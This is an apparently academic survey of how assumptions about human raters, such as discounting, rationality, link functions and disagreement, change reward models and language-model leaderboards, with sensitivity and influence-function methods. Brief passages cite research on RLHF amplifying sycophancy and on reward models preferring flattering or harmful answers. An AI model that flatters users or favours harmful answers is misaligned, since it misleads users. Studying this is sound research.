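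When Yao and colleagues added a third person, only the true discount factors fitted. The same was true in two other small environments, where they searched over discount factors in steps of 0.01. They tested only particular environments and leave the general conditions to later work. The results also depend on everyone wanting the same thing. One of their motivating examples is an intensive care unit where doctors differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. If some doctors care more than others about avoiding a failed attempt, an analyst who assumes a shared reward may mistake that difference for a difference in patience.

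## Evidence from preference data used to train and rank language models

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true reward behind the comparisons that train a chatbot. An analyst can still measure how much the learned reward depends on the behavioural assumption by fitting the same comparisons under two behavioural models and comparing the results. If both models fit equally well, the comparisons cannot show which is right, as with held-out choices.

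Which assumptions matter depends on what the raters compare. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) points out that language-model training usually treats a whole response as a single step. The discount factor then drops out, and no number of comparisons can reveal it. The remaining assumptions concern the shape of the noise, how careful the raters are, and whether they all want the same thing. Discounting matters again when raters compare sequences of steps, such as two attempts by an AI agent to repair a program. The analyst must then also assume what raters judge about a sequence.

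### Judging the outcome or the decisions

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters compare the total reward within each clip, which Knox and colleagues call its partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much its decisions cost compared with the best ones available. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting,

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

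where V(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. Both models then feed the difference between two clips into the logistic formula.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Two clips each last two steps and start five steps from the goal. The first ends three steps away and the second ends seven steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that raters will prefer the first 98% of the time.

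When outcomes are uncertain, the regret model sums V(s) − Q(s, a) over a clip's steps, so luck does not affect the total. Buying a lottery ticket that wins raises a clip's partial return but still adds regret. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people can judge clips by either measure, and that the regret model assumes raters can recognise good decisions.

With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, regret-based preferences determine the best policies even if the discount factor is unknown, but preferences based on partial return may not. If we add 2 to the reward of every step in the robot example, both clips gain 4 and no preference changes, but the robot now earns 1 per step and does best by never reaching its goal. Partial return can also fail when raters make no errors. A gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10 is better than a safe 0, while one with equal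 chances of winning 9 and losing 10 is worse. Raters who always choose the higher partial return will rank the win above the safe option and the loss below it with either gamble, so we could learn the size of the win only from the errors of noisy raters.

Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery vehicle moving on a grid, to test which model describes people better. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties for road surfaces. The regret model predicted the workers' preferences better, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. The researchers could score those policies because they had set the rewards themselves. People may judge an AI agent's work differently from a game with stated rules.

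According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the usual method of fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption, so its success is not evidence for one over the other.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where raters judge by regret but the analyst assumes they judge by partial return. The fitted "reward" is then the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. In the robot example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. The advantage differs from the true reward only by a shaping term with h = V, so it ranks policies correctly as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

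However, changing the discount factor afterwards has no effect on the best policy. The best action already scores zero in every state and everything else scores less, so a patient planner and an impatient one will choose alike. A builder who learned from short-sighted raters, and then planned with a higher discount factor to compensate, would get the short-sighted policy back. (This assumes that the analyst sets the best actions to zero. The partial-return model leaves that constant open, and a positive one could again reward the robot for never finishing.)

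### When the curve from reward to choice is wrong

In most preference models, the probability that raters choose response A over response B is F(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and F is an increasing function called the link function. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), this implies that each annotator adds a personal bias to a response's fixed value. These biases correspond to the private shocks in the economists' model. Assuming normally distributed biases instead would change little, as the first section showed.

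Other shapes do more damage. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, simulates raters with the curve

F(u) = ½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

At s = 0 this is logistic. At s = 1.5 it is almost flat near zero, which could describe raters who barely notice small differences in quality. A reward gap of 1 then produces a 56% majority, and a gap of 2 produces 94%. Bradley–Terry converts these shares into gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the second gap looks more than eleven times as large as the first when it is only twice as large.

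As earlier sections showed, a wrong curve distorts the size of a gap in a direct comparison but not its direction. Scores fitted to many comparisons also keep the right order if every response is compared with the same mix of other responses, because a better response is then preferred more often on average. Reward-model data rarely have this balance. Sun and colleagues contrast such data with a leaderboard built from 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Reward models avoid estimating each score separately by predicting scores from features of the text.

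With so few comparisons, assuming the wrong curve can reverse the order. Suppose the true rewards are 2 for A, 1.5 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, and the raters' choices follow Kallus's curve with s = 1.5.

| Comparison | True gap | Share for the better response | Gap inferred by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 1 | 56% | 0.24 |
| C with D | 1 | 56% | 0.24 |
| B with D | 1.5 | 75% | 1.10 |

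If raters make only these three comparisons, Bradley–Terry places A 0.48 above D and B 1.10 above D, so it ranks B over A. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), a paper on statistical models for testing language models, cites a more reassuring result from Li and Duan (1989). In a regression, using the wrong link function typically only multiplies the estimates by an unknown constant, which preserves their order. That result depends on how the features are distributed, and no single constant relates the true and inferred scores in the example above.

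Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because its purpose is to identify the better one. An ordinary classifier trained to predict which responses win can also do this. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base language models, two datasets and six levels of annotation noise, and report that the classifiers were an effective alternative. The right order is enough for a builder who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, but not for the usual form of reinforcement learning, which divides each response's score by a constant and multiplies its original probability by the exponential of the result. If that constant is one, a score gap of 1 multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by 2.7, and a gap wrongly inferred as 2 multiplies it by 7.4.

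#### Leaving the curve unspecified

Kallus drops the logistic assumption and lets the link be any rising curve. In Tamer's example of four cases, this left the unknown weight anywhere between 0 and 1. Kallus shows that the data narrow the possibilities much further when the comparisons cover score gaps of every size. Suppose two sets of scores, each with its own curve, fit the same choices. Then some rising function m converts every gap under the first set into the corresponding gap under the second. Under both sets, the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The only rising functions with this property are straight lines through zero, so the two sets of scores can differ only in scale and by a constant for each prompt. The builder's limit on how far training may move the language model from its starting point then determines the scale.

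This argument requires the same curve for every pair. If the curve can change from pair to pair, and we assume only that the better response wins more than half the time, we can generally tell from the data which response is better but not by how much.

Kallus compared three methods of this kind with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO assumes a logistic link. Kallus ran the first test 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 simulated comparisons among ten possible actions. All the methods did well at s = 0, and DPO got worse as s increased. A method that estimates the curve by local averaging did best at every s. Another, which fits a rising step function, was hardly affected by s but performed less well.

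In the second test, Kallus trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on responses to 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and Kallus again simulated the choices. DPO deteriorated in the same way, but there were only four repetitions, and Kallus recommends reading the results qualitatively. The two tests show how wrongly assuming a logistic curve harms performance, but not whether human raters depart from that curve. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which proposes another method that works without knowledge of the link, likewise warns that the loss in performance could be "non-negligible".

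### Raters who are not equally careful

If all raters share one rationality parameter β, its value only rescales the rewards. If half the raters have β = 2 and half have β = 0.5, and both groups judge every pair equally often, their combined choices follow a non-logistic curve. A reward gap of 1 then gives a 75% majority and a gap of 4 gives 94%. Fitting Bradley–Terry to these majorities gives estimated gaps of 1.1 and 2.8. The order is still right, but the larger gap is estimated at 2.5 times the smaller one instead of four times.

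If careful and careless raters judge different pairs, the inferred ranking can be wrong. Suppose A is better than a reference response by 1, and careful raters choose it 88% of the time. C is better than the same reference by 2, but careless raters judge that pair and choose C only 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit gives gaps of 2 for A and 1 for C, so it ranks the worse response first. This could easily happen if a company sends medical questions to experts and everything else to crowdworkers. Recording who made each comparison would let an analyst estimate a separate β for each group, provided the groups also judge some of the same pairs.

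Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. They then set

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls.

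The main test used a dataset of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases designed to provoke 29 biases. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the unbiased one. They trained a reward model on these choices and then used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Afterwards it did so 67.6% of the time with the adjusted β, but only about 1.7% with a fixed β. Fixed values from 0.1 to 1 all gave similarly poor results, as we would expect if a fixed β only rescales the reward. When the raters chose biased and unbiased answers equally often, the figures were 82.7% with the adjusted β and 47.9% with a fixed β. A smaller dataset showed the same pattern, but it had only 21 test questions.

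The adjusted β is better understood as a weight on evidence than as a description of how people choose. No positive β can make a Boltzmann rater choose the worse answer three times in four. The adjusted β also depends on which answer the rater picked, so the formula no longer gives probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the unbiased answer is better by 2, and β is 0.9 if the rater chooses it and 0.1 if the rater chooses the other. The formula gives a probability of 0.86 for the first choice and 0.45 for the second, which add up to 1.31. With three biased choices to one unbiased choice, the language-model judge's adjustment makes the reward model favour the minority's answer whenever β for the unbiased choice is more than three times β for the biased one.

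The result therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was one point at most. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find those the judge usually got wrong, and reversed its scores for them. They could make this correction because the questions had correct answers. There may be none to check against when raters are expressing what they value, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism.

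### Raters who want different things

So far we have assumed that each response has one true reward and that raters differ only in how well they perceive it. Suppose instead that the raters make no errors but disagree about three responses.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 15% | B | A | C |
| 25% | B | C | A |
| 5% | C | B | A |

In pairwise comparisons, raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 70% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, although A wins most of its comparisons against each of the other two.

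Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry ranks responses by their average win rate, or Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer a response to each of the others. In this example, it is 62.5% for A, 70% for B and 17.5% for C. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, changing any one score cannot improve the likelihood, so each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. A higher-scoring response has a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so the scores and the average win rates rank the responses identically. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for each response.

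B has a reasonable claim to first place, since nobody ranks it last and 30% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses, and mention the familiar objection that it can reward blandness. But several seemingly technical choices would put A first. Many companies replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and A wins both of its contests. The ranking also depends on the mix of responses. B's advantage comes from beating C heavily, so A has the higher average win rate if fewer than one response in six is like C. The number of rewordings of C that a language model produces can therefore determine whether A or B scores higher, even if no rater changes their mind.

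In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) do not assume that Bradley–Terry is true. They define a score directly as a function of the preference probabilities, estimate those probabilities with any machine-learning method, and correct for the resulting bias so that the confidence intervals remain valid. An analyst still has to choose among several scores. One option is the set of scores whose differences come closest to the observed log odds. Another is rank centrality, which scores each response by the share of time a person would spend on it in the long run if they kept switching to other responses, with probabilities proportional to how many raters prefer them to the current one. These two options give different results for the three responses above.

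| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate (Borda) | 62.5% | 70% | 17.5% | B |
| Bradley–Terry, maximum likelihood | 1.44 | 1.67 | 0 | B |
| Closest fit to the log odds | 0.35 | 0.91 | −1.26 | B |
| Rank centrality | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | A |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

More data would not settle this disagreement, because all five rows use exact preference probabilities. Choosing between them means judging how to weigh raters against one another.

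None of these rules accounts for how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20. Showing the information is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it. If the low-income students gained only 0.5, the average would be −0.7 and the comparisons would be the same. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Bradley–Terry does recover it if the unrecorded influences on raters are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That condition fails here because the grant matters much more to some users than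 to others.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 55% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 42.5%, and A would come first.

#### Detecting disagreement in real data

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden disagreement in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where raters chose the more helpful response in half the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. The rest comes from influences missing from the model's input, such as which instruction the rater followed.

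In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In another version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without being given any information about it. But their figures for the same data differ so much that r² is more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring how much raters disagree.

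Mixing the two criteria also reduced safety. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. In the second version of the method, ranking responses by the low end of their predicted range instead of the mean reduced this rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. This is some of the best evidence from real labels because the researchers knew which instruction the raters had followed, whereas no such record exists when raters differ in what they value.

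Disagreement can also produce cycles, which no set of scores can fit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, two of which share a trait, such as agreeing with the user's mistaken opinion. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. If we weight each response by how often the language model produces it, the average log odds favour the responses with the trait by 0.32, but the Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.07 lower for those responses on average. The preferences were chosen to produce this reversal, so the example does not show how common it is.

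*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as if they were the same. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A larger network can't remove such a cycle. A more detailed representation of the text reduces the first part but exposes more cycles, which increases the second. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbots, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, extra detail could not raise the lowest achievable loss, because a model could ignore it, so the increase in the total at high levels of detail probably reflects limited data or imperfect training.

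### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry formula to rank whole language models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, users vote between two models' answers to the same prompt. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ask how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change which model ranks first.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they use derivatives. They give each vote a weight of one and calculate how fast the scores change as that weight changes. For vote n, between models i and j, the rate is

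H⁻¹xₙ(yₙ − pₙ)

where yₙ is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost, pₙ is the predicted chance that i wins, and xₙ is a list with 1 for i, −1 for j and zeros elsewhere. The matrix H measures how sharply the likelihood curves around the best fit. Removing the vote changes the scores by approximately the negative of this amount. To test whether the second model could overtake the first, Huang and colleagues pick the votes whose removal would shrink the gap the most, delete them, and fit the scores again exactly. A reversal they report has therefore really happened. The search can miss smaller sets of votes, so a failure to find a reversal does not prove that the ranking is robust.

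| Data | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
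| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| Professional basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |

In the historical Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. Since two votes could reverse the order, the top two scores were almost equal, and ordinary sampling error might also have reversed it.

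This check measures how much a ranking of language models depends on particular votes. It does not test a behavioural assumption, because Huang and colleagues use the same Bradley–Terry formula before and after removing the votes. A ranking could stay the same after many votes are removed and still be wrong because most voters prefer longer answers.

The behavioural model affects which votes have the most influence. Suppose a strong language model leads a weak one by 4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so it is expected to lose less than 2% of the time. A loss then has a large influence on its score. If the analyst assumes that 10% of votes are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, the same loss has only about a quarter as much influence. An analyst who finds that two surprising votes decide a ranking should therefore refit it with an allowance for random votes.

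A version for reward models would need a specific conclusion to test, such as that honest answers score higher than flattering ones on average over a fixed set of prompts. It would also need a substitute for H⁻¹, because large networks cause the same difficulty here as for the sensitivity matrix Λ. An analyst could hold most of the network fixed and calculate each comparison's influence on the final layer alone. Removing all the comparisons from one rater, or all those about one prompt, would often be more informative than removing individual ones, because errors within such a group are likely to be related. To test a behavioural assumption, the analyst would instead keep every comparison and change either the assumed curve, the β of each group of raters, or the discount factor (for sequences of steps).

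The exact refit takes the most computing time. On a leaderboard with about 50,000 votes, the whole check takes under three minutes on a laptop. A reward model would have to be retrained completely, and its scores also vary with the random starting point and the order of the data. The analyst would therefore also have to retrain it several times on the full data, to confirm that a reversal came from the missing comparisons and not from this variation.

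## A worked sensitivity report for a small reward model

Before turning to large networks, we apply all the checks to one model small enough to solve by hand. The numbers are invented.

Option A pays 1 now, and option B pays an unknown reward r ten steps later. In 1,000 choices between them, people take B 60% of the time. A third item, C, has a known reward of 2, but nobody has compared it with B. We want to know whether B or C is worth more to someone who could have either immediately.

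With logistic noise, the log odds of choosing B are β(γ¹⁰r − 1). The data put them at ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405, so

r = (1 + ln 1.5/β) / γ¹⁰

At γ = 0.99 and β = 1, r is 1.554, and C ranks above B.

### One estimate under several assumptions

Sampling error is very unlikely to change this ranking. The standard error of r is about 0.071, which gives a 95% interval of 1.41 to 1.69. C's reward of 2 is more than six standard errors above the estimate, so a report that covered only sampling error would present the ranking as settled.

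The robustness table gives r for other values of γ and β. B ranks above C wherever r is more than 2.

| γ | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.002 | 1.554 | 1.330 |
| 0.97 | 2.46 | 1.91 | 1.63 |
| 0.95 | 3.02 | 2.35 | 2.009 |
| 0.90 | 5.19 | 4.03 | 3.45 |

All twelve cells reproduce the 60% exactly, so we could not identify the right cell by collecting more choices of the same kind. An analyst who assumed γ = 0.95 and β = 1 would report an interval of 2.14 to 2.56 and would be just as sure that B is better.

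The elasticity of r with respect to the discount factor γ is −10, because r is proportional to γ⁻¹⁰, so a 1% fall in γ raises r by about 10%. The slope at the baseline is −15.7. Extrapolating r linearly from there predicts 2.18 at γ = 0.95, where the true value is 2.35, and 2.97 at γ = 0.90, where the true value is 4.03. Extrapolating log r against log γ gives the exact answer because the relationship is linear. The elasticity with respect to the rationality parameter β is only −0.29, but β could quite plausibly be half its baseline value, which few people would defend for γ, and halving β is enough to put B marginally ahead.

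The breakdown point is where r reaches 2. With β = 1, r reaches 2 at γ = 0.965. If a step is a month, the ranking holds unless people discount the future by more than about 53% a year, compared with 13% at the baseline. With γ fixed at 0.99, r reaches 2 at β = 0.501. Accounting for sampling error moves both breakdown points closer to the baseline. If we use the one-sided 95% upper limit for the share choosing B, the ranking holds only down to γ = 0.972 or β = 0.63.

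When both assumptions may be wrong, the breakdown frontier is

β = ln 1.5 / (2γ¹⁰ − 1)

and C ranks above B only if β is above this value. The required β is 0.501 at γ = 0.99, 0.854 at γ = 0.97 and 2.05 at γ = 0.95. Below γ = 0.933 the ranking fails for every β, because even people who never err would have to value B at more than 2 to choose it over A.

The shape of the noise matters less here. Normal noise with the same spread gives r = 1.614 and moves the breakdown value of γ from 0.965 to 0.969. If the noise can take any shape that favours neither option, the ranking at the baseline values of γ and β holds for every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.039 from the logistic. The normal distribution's divergence is about 0.011, so distributions not much further from the logistic could reverse the ranking.

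### Why the rationality parameter matters here

Changing a β shared by everyone usually only rescales the rewards, but here it can change their order because some rewards are already known, as in the two-benefit example. A is fixed at 1 and C at 2. We infer from the choices that B's discounted value exceeds A's by 0.405 units of noise, and β determines how many units of reward that is. Halving β doubles the excess from 0.405 to 0.811 units of reward while A and C stay fixed, so B can exceed C.

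Builders create the same situation when they add a learned score to a reward they set by hand, such as a fixed penalty for each extra word. The size of the learned score then determines how often it outweighs the penalty, so the conventional choice of β now affects the result.

New data could remove most of the doubt. Choices between A and C, both available now, would measure β, since people would take C 73% of the time if β is 1 and 62% if it is 0.5. Offering B after five steps instead of ten would help measure γ. With β = 1, people would take B 62% of the time if γ is 0.99 and 69% if γ is 0.95. Offering B and C at the same delay would be simpler still, because under any of these models people would then choose the better one more often, whatever β and γ are.

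### Refitting the last layer of a neural reward model

A neural reward model often turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum w·h. If we freeze everything before the last layer, fitting w to comparisons is a logistic regression. A small penalty on large weights gives this regression a single best fit, so all the methods for small models apply.

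The analyst computes the embeddings once, then refits w for each combination of assumptions about, for example, the share of random answers, the shape of the noise and the β of each group of raters. To vary the discount factor in comparisons of multi-step attempts, the analyst needs an embedding for each step.

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training time is saved by freezing the language model. On 10,000 comparisons, a small three-layer network that took embeddings as input trained in 28 seconds on ordinary processors. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, took 4,755 seconds on a graphics processor, even though it updated only a small set of added weights. At those speeds, a grid of 125 combinations would take just under an hour with the small network and almost seven days with Gemma 2B.

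The small model is not always a good substitute for the larger, fine-tuned one. In tests with simulated annotators, Sun and colleagues found that it matched the larger model on harmlessness data but did worse on helpfulness data, where the larger model gained more from better and more plentiful labels. Freezing the early layers may also hide some sensitivity, because those layers might have learned different features under another assumption. Fixing the preference parameters hid sensitivity in the marriage study too. A few full refits at the corners of the grid would show how much sensitivity the small model misses.

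Freezing all but the last layer of a reward model is already common for other reasons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates only the last layer during reinforcement learning, because training the whole model would take too much compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten last layers on the same data with a frozen base. The variance of a response's score across the ten averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets, or a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variance may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of one layer's scores doesn't change how it ranks responses. Still, an analyst should compare the effect of changing an assumption with the variation between fits that share the same assumption, measuring both by score gaps between responses to the same prompt.

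### Differentiating the fitted network

To cover the whole network without refitting it, the analyst can differentiate the fitted optimum. Let L(θ; a) be the training loss, where θ is the list of weights and a is an assumption such as the share of random answers. With no Bellman equation to satisfy, Lau's linear system reduces to

H dθ/da = −∂²L/∂θ∂a

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The right-hand side measures how changing the assumption tilts the loss. In the example, with the loss averaged over choices, H is 0.196 and the mixed derivative for γ is 3.08, so the slope is −3.08/0.196 = −15.7, as before. For any output φ of the model, such as the score gap between two responses, the total effect is

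dφ/da = ∂φ/∂a − (∂φ/∂θ)′H⁻¹(∂²L/∂θ∂a)

An influence function is the case where a is the weight on one training example, as in the leaderboard check by Huang and colleagues. Machine-learning researchers have spent years making influence functions work for large networks, and a sensitivity report can reuse most of their methods, changing only the mixed derivative.

The hard part is H⁻¹. Nobody can store the Hessian of a large network, but a computer can multiply it by a vector at roughly the cost of a few training steps. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) approximates the inverse by the series

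H⁻¹ ≈ I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

which works if the curvature in every direction is between 0 and 2. (Rescaling the loss takes care of the upper limit.) Adding terms is equivalent to taking gradient-descent steps towards the new optimum. In the example, ten terms give 89% of the true slope. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, ten terms would give only 1%, so a short series largely ignores the flat directions in which large networks abound.

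Another approach replaces H with a simpler matrix. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices, and EK-FAC corrects the scale of the result in each direction. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared these approximations with the full Hessian in small networks that classify handwritten digits. More accurate curvature generally gave influence estimates that better predicted the results of retraining, and EK-FAC usually did better than K-FAC. All the methods did worse in deeper networks. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combined EK-FAC with the series above, which gave significantly better estimates than EK-FAC alone.

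Such methods are feasible for reward models. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied one to a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3-8B, with 42 million trainable weights and 15,000 comparisons. They compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduced the storage for the whole dataset from about 2.4 terabytes to 4 gigabytes. When they reversed some labels to favour longer or more flattering responses, their method found these labels better than several alternatives did. People also reviewed 100 comparisons that the method had flagged in the original data, and judged 47 to be mislabelled. Finding bad labels requires only a rough ordering of the comparisons, but a sensitivity report must also give the size of the effect.

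### How well the derivatives predict retraining

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several methods against actual retraining in *dattri-LLM*. They trained three language models on 512 short passages, removed 50 of the passages one at a time, and repeated the training each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss on 64 other passages, and the time each method took on one graphics processor.

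| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (103 s) | 0.63 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |

EK-FAC uses only the finished model. The other methods follow the training run step by step, and AdamW-influence also accounts for how the Adam optimiser rescales each update. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), ignoring the optimiser is the largest source of error in methods that follow the run. The remaining error depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

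A correlation of 0.4 is high enough to help choose which assumptions to check with a refit, but too low to use for correcting a score. The tests also cover single passages, whereas changing β for a group of raters changes the weight of all their comparisons. The errors for individual comparisons might then cancel or accumulate.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain why the Hessian formula's estimates can differ from the results of retraining. The formula matches retraining well for logistic regression, which is encouraging for the last-layer approach. In neural networks, they traced most of the discrepancy to three causes.

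Large networks have many optima. The formula describes how the current optimum would shift, which is roughly what would happen if training resumed from the fitted weights. Retraining from scratch may lead to a different optimum, with different scores, even under the same assumptions.

Analysts also add a constant to the diagonal of H so that they can invert it, a step called damping. This penalises movement away from the current weights, which shrinks the estimated sensitivity and can make a reward model look more robust than it is. In the example, a damping constant of 0.1 would change the slope from −15.7 to −10.4. The same constant would remove 99% of the response in a direction with a curvature of 0.001.

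Early stopping causes the third problem. Builders usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The derivation assumes that the slope of the loss is zero, but at that point it is not. If the analyst checks the derivative by training further under a new assumption, some of the change will come from the extra training alone.

#### Following the whole training run

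An analyst can avoid all three problems by differentiating through the training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) shows how to compute the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to any continuous part of the training setup, which would include β, γ or an assumed error rate. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applies this method to the weights on training examples. For Gemma 2B, its predictions of the effect of removing a random 1% of the data had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while earlier methods did no better than chance. Accuracy fell for removals as large as 20%, as we would expect from a linear approximation. The method also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes, so the analyst may have to alter the procedure.

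Differentiating through training takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, for each output measured. Refitting is better when there are only a few assumptions. With three assumptions, refitting twice for each takes six training runs, captures curvature as well as slope, and shows the effect on every output. Differentiating through training is worthwhile when there are hundreds of assumptions, such as a separate β for every rater, and only one or two outputs to measure.

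It can also fail badly on long runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a language model with 86 million weights from scratch for 30,518 steps. The derivatives grew at every step of the backward calculation until 45% of the results overflowed. Limiting their growth kept the results finite, but they correlated with retraining at only about 0.2, close to chance. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. Fine-tuning a reward model takes far fewer steps than training a language model from scratch, but these results show that derivatives can be finite and still inaccurate.

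Even the accurate results applied only to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old one, but patterns across whole kinds of text recurred. For a reward model, this suggests reporting sensitivity to β for groups of raters instead of individual raters, and averaging over several seeds.

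### Scores, chosen responses and policies

Scores can change a lot without affecting what a system does. In the example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97 raises r by 23%, but C is still the chosen response. Lowering γ by another 0.005 raises r by much less but changes the chosen response to B. A report should therefore also include how often the chosen response changes.

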